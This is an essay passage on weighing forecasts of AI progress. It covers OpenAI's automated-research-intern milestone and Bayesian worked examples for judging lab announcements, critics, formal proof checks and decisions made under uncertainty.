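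The score behind this apparently very large miss came from only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and a reader pointed out that earlier models had together already solved three. The panel also disagreed widely, and a quarter of the superforecasters had predicted at least 60% by 2030.

Forecasters who expected similar effects often had conflicting reasons. Some saw the high value of AI companies and the rush to build data centres as a bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring in far more revenue without more staff. Averaging their numbers hides this disagreement, even though the two explanations lead to very different expectations for later years. The panel has since raised its expectations of AI, so these figures are a better guide to how it reasoned a year ago than to what it believes now.

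### Disagreements about facts and about words

Several of these forecasts concern different events, so their dates are hard to compare without first comparing the events. Amodei's forecast in the table comes from Patel's February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. The 90% figure comes from thezvi's summary, *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*.

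| Forecaster | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Amodei | A "country of geniuses in a data center" | Within a few years; 90% within ten |
| AI Futures Project | AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
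| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | AI better than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Part of the ten-year gap between Patel's 2030 and Erdil's 2040 is probably a difference in definitions, because "full automation" presumably includes physical work, and software could match the best lawyers long before robots could install a kitchen. Erdil and Kokotajlo, by contrast, disagree about a fact, since they give 20% and over 50% to the same event by the same date.

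The term "recursive self-improvement" causes similar confusion. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, opposes letting AI control the development of its successors with little human oversight. He does not object to people using AI to build better AI, which he calls a longstanding practice. Two people could agree on every measurement of Anthropic's progress and still disagree about whether self-improvement has begun if they define the term differently. Ball also reports that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, but the word "may" makes that statement nearly impossible to prove wrong.

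Some of the disagreement about facts should shrink within 13 months. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated during 2027. Suppose that means 55%, and that Erdil would say 10%. Full automation in 2027 would then favour Kokotajlo's view by 5.5 to one, while its absence would favour Erdil's by two to one (90/45). The AI Futures Project's forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows progress substantially, so the project should say in advance how large a slowdown would void the forecast. Erdil has also made predictions for 2027, including AI that can beat any game on Steam, the largest online store for computer games, and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

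### OpenAI's research intern

In an October 2025 livestream, Sam Altman said it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). The first milestone has already come due. His statement gave a date for each milestone but didn't specify the tasks the system would have to do, how often it would have to succeed, or who would judge the results.

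On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had met the first target "according to our measurements". It described a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This description gives a task length but still no success rate, and OpenAI itself judged whether it had met the target.

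The company published unusually detailed evidence. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the company's agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for every eight hours of human labour, but rarely did high-level planning. An agent's workday measures effort, not useful results. Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи* reports that on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes over six months needed at least one human intervention.

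OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (18 November 2026) estimates that agents working alone in October completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. Success rates by type of work ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Eight hours is one working day, so the rate for tasks of "a few days" is probably below 35%.

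Whether OpenAI met the target depends on what one expects of an intern. Its agents can evidently do some multi-day tasks with guidance, which is all the definition requires. A manager who handed them several days' work would usually not get it back finished. But human interns need help too, and nobody has published their success rate on the same tasks. A fair scorer would say that OpenAI met the target as defined and note that the definition was easy to satisfy.

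The November figures are more useful for judging the 2028 target. Success on the four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% in March to 35% in October, so the odds of success grew about 3.6-fold in seven months. If the odds kept growing at that rate, agents would complete about 92% of such tasks by March 2028, 17 months later. This is a rough extrapolation from two points, and the mix of tasks may change as researchers hand over harder work. Even if it held, OpenAI would have agents that reliably did a day's work on request, but a "legitimate AI researcher" would also have to decide what was worth doing. Observers should therefore watch whether high-level planning stays rare.

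### From a median to the next two years

People who have to plan often care less about a median date than about the chance that something will happen soon. If the yearly chance is constant and the median is m years away, the chance that the event happens within t years is

1 − 0.5<sup>t/m</sup>

Erdil's median of 2040 is 14 years away, which gives a chance of about 9% within two years. If a lab leader's median is two years away, the harshest reading of Todd's rule for correcting company leaders' dates triples that to six years, which gives a chance of about 21% within two years. The medians were 12 years apart before the correction, but the corrected near-term chances are close enough that both would justify some of the same precautions. An observer who trusted the two forecasters equally would put the chance at about 15%.

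A constant yearly chance suits events like the decay of an atom, which is no closer to happening after a long wait. On this assumption, if 2040 came without full automation, the median would move to 2054. Progress in AI accumulates, so if full automation still needs many advances, its chance should be small at first and grow as they arrive. A simple alternative is to start the yearly chance at zero and raise it in proportion to the time that has passed, which changes the exponent t/m in the formula to (t/m)<sup>2</sup>.

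| Median | Within two years, constant chance | Within two years, rising chance |
|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 9% | 1% |
| 7 years | 18% | 5% |
| 6 years | 21% | 7% |

The seven-year row comes from a LEAP survey question about when three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each report a value of at least $10 billion. The median expert gave a 50% chance by the end of 2032, seven years away, and 5% by the end of 2027. If the chance were the same each year, the 2027 figure would be 18%, so the experts' answers fit a chance that rises over time far better.

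Erdil's own numbers depart from the constant chance in the other direction. He gives about 20% to an intelligence explosion before 2029, roughly twice what a constant chance with his 2040 median would imply for full automation. Both numbers make sense if he thinks that either the software feedback loop works and everything happens quickly, or it doesn't and automation takes decades. If an explosion would soon lead to full automation, the other 80% of cases need only a 37.5% chance of automation by 2040 for the total to reach 50%. A curve fitted only to the median would not show this, so it is better to ask forecasters for probabilities at several dates.

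Stretching long forecasts threefold is also hard to justify. Todd's rule comes largely from promises about the next six months, which companies usually make about products they are already building. Testing or a late release may delay those products by a few months, and would add about the same to a ten-year forecast. Growth that is slower than assumed does lengthen the wait in proportion. Nine doublings take 36 months at four months each and about 50 months at 5.5. But a long forecast may also depend on an invention that nobody has made yet and that could take any length of time, or on AI speeding up its own development, which could bring the later stages forward. An observer can't infer from a lag measured over months which of these will matter over ten years.

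### Spending, hiring and bets

A forecaster who stakes something on a prediction probably believes it. But someone who expects superintelligence to transform or destroy the economy has little use for winnings paid afterwards, so an ordinary bet gives them little reason to accept. The sceptic can solve this by paying first. Suppose a sceptic gives a believer $1,000 now, and the believer agrees to pay back $2,000 in 2030 if superintelligence has not arrived. Ignoring interest, the deal is worthwhile for the believer only if they put the chance of superintelligence by then above 50%, and for the sceptic only if they put it below 50%. Observers can therefore learn more from a believer's refusal of this deal than from a refusal of an ordinary bet.

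Companies make larger bets when they order computing power years ahead. In the February interview, Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic did not buy more computing power if AGI was so close. thezvi thought the company's actions did not fully reflect its leader's optimism, but accepted the main defence, that a company growing about tenfold a year can go bankrupt if it overextends. A lab might give its own forecast a 70% chance, but know that if it bought enough computing power to match the forecast, a one-year delay would ruin it. It could sincerely believe the forecast and still refuse a 30% risk of ruin. Cautious spending is therefore evidence that a lab is not nearly certain of its forecast, but not that it disbelieves the forecast.

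Anthropic's later commitments of about $895 billion show that its managers expect very fast growth. But demand for ordinary AI products might justify much of that spending without any superintelligence, and investors share the risk. OpenAI offers evidence from its own staff, whose median use of coding agents in October would have cost a customer $2,400 a day. In a survey, the median researcher said they would have given up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the agents for three months. The usage is better evidence than the survey answer because nobody had to give up the computing power.

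Hiring is harder to interpret. OpenAI recorded 77% more working time on safety and alignment in September than in January, through new hires and transfers, which suggests it takes the risks of its forecasts seriously. A company that expected AI to replace beginners would recruit few of them. According to FRI, people with up to a year's experience make up about 7% of new hires at the top 15 technology companies, down from 15% in 2023. But some of its forecasters attributed the drop to the wider economy, and a company worried about a recession would also hire fewer beginners.

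Strong evidence that people sincerely believe something does not show that it is true. The programmers in METR's 2025 experiment sincerely misjudged how much AI had helped them. Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, argues that the competitive culture around the San Francisco labs amplifies every worry about AI, and notes that the main dangers people warned of in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive when predicted. Anxious colleagues can make one another more confident in a predicted date without adding any evidence. However, thezvi points out that insiders had been describing rapid acceleration for months before METR's investigation supported them. Their alarm was a good reason to ask for that investigation, and its findings now deserve more weight than the alarm did.

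## Combining the evidence: three worked cases

By late November, insiders' alarm, METR's investigation and several disputed trends all bore on the claim that AI was speeding up its own development. Most important claims come with a similar mixture, which an observer has to turn into one credence. Bayes' rule gives the same answer whatever order the evidence goes in, but some orders make mistakes less likely. This one works well:

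1. Set a prior from the base rate, before reading the speaker's case.
2. Ask how likely this speaker was to make the statement if it were true, and how likely if it were false.
3. Merge sources that depend on each other, so that a newspaper's summary of an announcement doesn't count as a second announcement.
4. Add the checks, such as an outside test or a formal proof.

The probabilities in these three cases are illustrative. Nobody has measured them, and another reader could defend different ones. Changing them one at a time after each calculation shows which ones matter.

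### A lab says its model solved a famous problem

The prior here is the credence that a well-informed person would have had the day before the announcement. It should be based on how often models succeed on hard problems. In December 2025 a team from Google DeepMind and several universities tried an AI agent on the 700 Erdős problems that Thomas Bloom's website then listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) reports that mathematicians reached a firm verdict on 200 of the agent's answers and judged 63 technically correct. But 50 of those 63 solved a misreading of the question, so only 13 of the 200 (6.5%) solved the intended problem. Nine of those 13 problems already had solutions in the literature. The best model in Adamczewski and Bloom's test solved 3% of its problems at the first attempt, so a prior of 5% is reasonable for systems like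 these.

A much higher figure, 71%, would make a bad prior. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) collected 32,944 mathematics papers that researchers had posted online between March and 20 August 2026. The papers in which AI had contributed to the mathematics dealt with 717 named open problems and described 510 of them (71%) as fully resolved. These are the researchers' own descriptions, and people seldom post a paper about a problem that AI failed to solve. Starting from 71% would also count the announcement twice, because the figure describes claims that people had already made.

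Base rates for AI also go out of date quickly. Jin and colleagues found that the share of papers with such a contribution from AI rose from 1.4% in March to 14.1% in August. After the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results, an observer might well start above 5% today.

Suppose the lab would announce 90% of real solutions, and would also announce a solution in 10% of the cases where the model had none, perhaps through an honest mistake. At a starting credence of 5%, the model has solved the problem in 50 out of 1,000 such cases. The lab announces 45 of those solutions, along with 95 false ones. The announcement therefore raises the credence to 45/140, or about 32%.

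A critic then calls the result hype. If this critic says that about 60% of real solutions and 95% of false ones, the credence falls from 32% to 23%. A specialist's report that a particular step fails should lower it far more. If specialists would report such a flaw in half of false solutions but only 2% of real ones, the credence falls from 32% to 2%. If the proof instead passes a formal check, which 95% of real solutions and 0.1% of false ones would do, the credence rises from 32% to 99.8%.

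| What changes | After the announcement | After a passed check |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 99.8% |
| Prior of 1% | 8% | 98.9% |
| Prior of 20% | 69% | 99.95% |
| Lab announces a solution in 30% of false cases | 14% | 99.3% |
| Lab announces a solution in 1% of false cases | 83% | 99.98% |
| Check passes 5% of false solutions | 32% | 90% |

The prior and the lab's reliability matter mostly before the check. The original figures imply that two in three such announcements are false, which is too pessimistic given the frontier labs' record in 2026. The 83% in the table may be closer to the trust a careful lab deserves.

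Once the proof has passed, the main concern is the check's own error rate, which depends mostly on whether the formal statement expresses the right problem. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) wrote formal statements of 50 recent theorems by hand and reviewed each one. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the statements, which the team corrected before release. They also mention a collection of 3,604 formal statements whose maintainers have accepted 511 corrections.

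If a fifth of new statements contain a mistake, and a quarter of those mistakes make the theorem easy enough to prove even when the real claim is false, the check would pass 5% of false solutions. The credence would then rise only to 90%. The 0.1% figure suits a statement that other people wrote and checked beforehand, as with the Riemann hypothesis. Experts can usually reduce the risk by checking the statements, without reading the whole proof. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites an analysis of another set of AI results in which the statements a person had to audit were only a small fraction of the material.

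Sometimes a specialist reports a flaw in a proof that has passed the check. Multiplying both ratios gives 95%, but it is better to find out what the flaw affects. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof with the Lean version and found that they differ. At one point the written proof bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version needs five. The three mathematicians do not say the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. Their finding is a reason to read the written proof more carefully, but it should hardly change anyone's credence in the theorem.

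They also give an example that needs only school algebra. The claim is that x<sup>3</sup> − x<sup>2</sup> − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a false proof, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)<sup>2</sup>, and asked it to translate the argument into Lean. The chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)<sup>2</sup>(x + 1), instead, and Lean accepted the result. The claim was true and the Lean proof was sound, but the original proof was wrong.

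### A lab withholds a model and calls it a large advance

Outsiders can't try the model, as most couldn't with Claude Mythos Preview. They first need to define "large advance", for example as completing at least twice as many of a fixed set of expert tasks as any earlier model. Suppose one new model in five meets that standard, so the prior is 20%. The lab would call a model a large advance in 90% of the cases where it is one and 40% of the cases where it isn't, since few companies describe a launch as ordinary. The lab's claim then raises the probability to 36%.

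A government institute then tests the model and reports a favourable result. If 80% of large advances and 15% of lesser models would do that well, the credence rises to 75%. Finally, a critic who has not used the model dismisses it. This critic would dismiss 70% of large advances and 90% of lesser models, so the credence falls only to 70%.

| Number that changes | Values tried | Final credence |
|---|---|---|
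| Prior | 10% to 40% | 51% to 86% |
| Chance that the lab praises a lesser model this highly | 70% to 20% | 57% to 82% |
| Chance that a lesser model does this well in the test | 40% to 5% | 47% to 88% |
| Chance that the critic dismisses a large advance | 30% to 90% | 50% to 75% |

Over these ranges, the quality of the test makes the most difference, so an observer with an hour to spare should spend it on the institute's report. The observer should mainly check whether the institute gave older models the same tools and budget, and whether it used a different benchmark from the lab's.

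The lab's word can even count against the claim if the lab has chosen weak evidence to support it. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) studied this in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, using a game about five sticks, each between one and nine inches long. A contestant saw all five and wanted to convince a judge that they averaged more than five inches, but could show only one. If the contestant shows the longest stick and it is six inches, the other four must be six inches or less. If all lengths were equally likely, those four would average about 3.5 inches and all five about 4, so the six-inch stick counts against the contestant's claim even though it is longer than five inches.

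Two thirds of the 723 participants expected contestants to show their strongest stick. When these people saw weak evidence, they moved towards the opposite conclusion, averaging about 35 on a scale where 50 was neutral. The others stayed at 50. Similarly, if a lab could have picked from dozens of benchmarks but supports its claim of a large advance with a two-point gain on one of them, an observer can infer that it probably had no stronger result to show.

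### A critic and an insider say that progress is stalling

Suppose the claim is that the best models will improve much less over the next year than they did over the last, and the prior is 15%. A critic who makes this claim every year repeats it. If the critic would make it in 98% of years when it is true and 95% of years when it is false, the credence rises from 15% to 15.4%. An employee of a frontier lab, usually an optimist, then says the same thing. Suppose this person would say it 30% of the time if it were true and 3% if it were false. The employee's statement alone would raise the credence from 15% to 64%, and including the critic's adds less than one percentage point.

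The critic's arguments may still be worth checking, but testimony is informative only to the extent that the speaker would not have given it anyway. Because the critic warns of stalling every year, a year without that warning would be more informative than another repetition. With the same numbers, its absence would lower the credence from 15% to 7%.

Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, apply this reasoning to newspapers that endorse candidates for US president. In their model, a newspaper forms an impression of how good the Democrat is compared with the Republican, and endorses the Democrat if the impression is above the paper's cutoff. A left-leaning paper has a low cutoff and a right-leaning paper a high one. Readers know the cutoff but learn only which side of it the impression fell on. If impressions follow a bell curve, the average impression behind an endorsement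 of the Democrat, in standard deviations, is

φ(p) / (1 − Φ(p))

where p is the cutoff, φ(p) is the height of the curve there and 1 − Φ(p) is the share of impressions above it. For a paper with a cutoff two standard deviations below the middle, the answer is 0.06. For a paper with a cutoff two standard deviations above, it is 2.4, so the unexpected endorsement should move readers about 40 times as far.

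The two economists then used surveys of about 32,000 people from the 2000 and 2004 elections to compare readers' voting intentions before and after their newspaper's endorsement. Endorsements that went against a paper's usual leaning had more influence, while those from extremely biased papers had little or none. According to The Brown Daily Herald's *surprising endorsements affect election study shows* (2008), unsurprising endorsements changed voters' preferences by less than 1%, and surprising ones by up to 3%. These results suggest that ordinary readers can make this kind of discount when they know where a source stands, but don't show that the surprising endorsements were right.

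The 64% depends heavily on why the insider spoke. If the insider is about to leave and start a company that uses a different method, a false alarm becomes more likely. Raising its probability from 3% to 15% lowers the result to 26%. The prior matters too, and after the gains of 2026 many people would put it below 15%. A prior of 5%, with the original figures for the insider, gives 34%.

### Mistakes in combining evidence

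Counting one source twice can distort an estimate more than a poor choice of prior. In the first case, someone who treats the lab's announcement and a news story based on it as independent evidence would multiply the odds by 9 twice and reach 81% instead of 32%.

*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) tested how often people make this mistake. Participants had to estimate a number from the independent estimates of four computers. One group saw the estimates themselves, which in one round were 12, 9, 10 and 0, with an average of 7.75. Another group saw the first computer's 12, then the average of 12 with each of the other estimates, which gave 10.5, 11 and 6. Participants knew how these figures were produced, so they could work back to the original four. But anyone who averaged the figures as shown got 9.9, because all four included the 12.

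Enke and Zimmermann scored the answers on a scale from 0, for a correct calculation, to 1, for ignoring the overlap completely. The median was 0.68 with the shared source and 0.05 without it. The error almost disappeared when there were only two messages to combine, and most people also avoided it when the experimenters gave them both versions of the task. People could do the arithmetic but often didn't notice the overlap. An observer can therefore avoid much of the problem by writing down where each report got its information before multiplying anything.

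Another mistake is to apply stricter standards to unwelcome claims. *Conservative Updating* (2021) models this as giving more weight to one's prior when the news contradicts it. Suppose a reader starts at 50% and accepts welcome evidence in full, but moves only half as far as Bayes' rule requires when the evidence is unwelcome. The reader then sees four pieces of evidence, alternately welcome and unwelcome, with likelihood ratios of 3 and 1/3. These cancel out, so the reader should end at 50%. Instead, the reader's credence moves to 75%, 62.5%, 83% and finally 73%. In the case of the withheld model, a reader who dislikes the lab might demand the institute's raw data but accept the critic's dismissal without asking whether the critic had used the model.

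Averaging a lab's 90% confidence with a critic's 10% to get 50%, as people who want to be fair often do, ignores how much each side knows. It also rewards exaggeration, since either side can shift the average by taking a more extreme position. In the first case, the credence ends at 2% if a specific flaw is found or 99.8% if the claim passes a check, and an observer couldn't tell which by averaging the two sides' opinions.

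Averaging can go wrong even when both speakers are honest and well calibrated. *Combining Expert Judgments* shows that, in a simple case, a person should multiply a calibrated expert's probabilities by their own prior probabilities instead of averaging the two. For a yes-or-no question, multiplying likelihood ratios has a similar effect. Suppose two forecasters both start at 20%, study separate evidence and each reach 60%. Each one's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 6, so together they raise the odds from 1:4 to 9:1, or 90%. Averaging the forecasts would give 60%, which would be right if both had studied the same evidence. Averaging is more useful when many people interpret the same evidence with different random errors, which is one reason the median did well in the 2022 forecasting tournament.

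### Acting before the dispute is over

Someone who has to make a decision may not need an exact credence. Suppose preparing costs C whether or not the claim is true, and prevents a loss of L if it is true. Without preparation, the expected loss is the probability p times L. Preparing is therefore worthwhile when

p > C / L

Suppose a company could speed up its software updates because of the withheld model. This would cost $50,000 and would prevent $500,000 of damage from attacks if the model really is a large advance, so it is worth doing if the probability of a large advance is above 10%. The company should act at the final credence of 70%, but it should also have acted at the prior of 20% and at 36%, when it had only the lab's word. It can therefore decide without settling the argument between the lab and the critic.

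Faster updates would also stop some ordinary attacks. If that saves $20,000 whether or not the claim is true, the net cost is $30,000 and the threshold falls to 6%. If the loss could bankrupt the company, preparing would be justified at an even lower probability, because one ruinous loss is worse than many small ones with the same total, and the formula doesn't account for that.

The exact credence matters when the precaution is more expensive. If the company had to spend $300,000 replacing an old system to prevent the same $500,000 loss, the threshold would be 60%. The estimate of 70% is above that, but several of the alternatives in the table are below it. The company should then look more closely at the institute's test before spending the money, if the delay is short.

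On 1 May 2026, while the argument about Claude Mythos Preview was still going on, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent software updates as AI exposed hidden flaws, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* noted that the public still had no access to Mythos Preview.

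Australia's cyber agency repeated the advice to update software promptly. According to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*, it also accepted one of the critics' main points, that cheap open-weight models could reproduce many of the discoveries credited to Mythos. That is a reason to be less impressed by Anthropic's model, but it makes updating more urgent, because attackers can already download those models.
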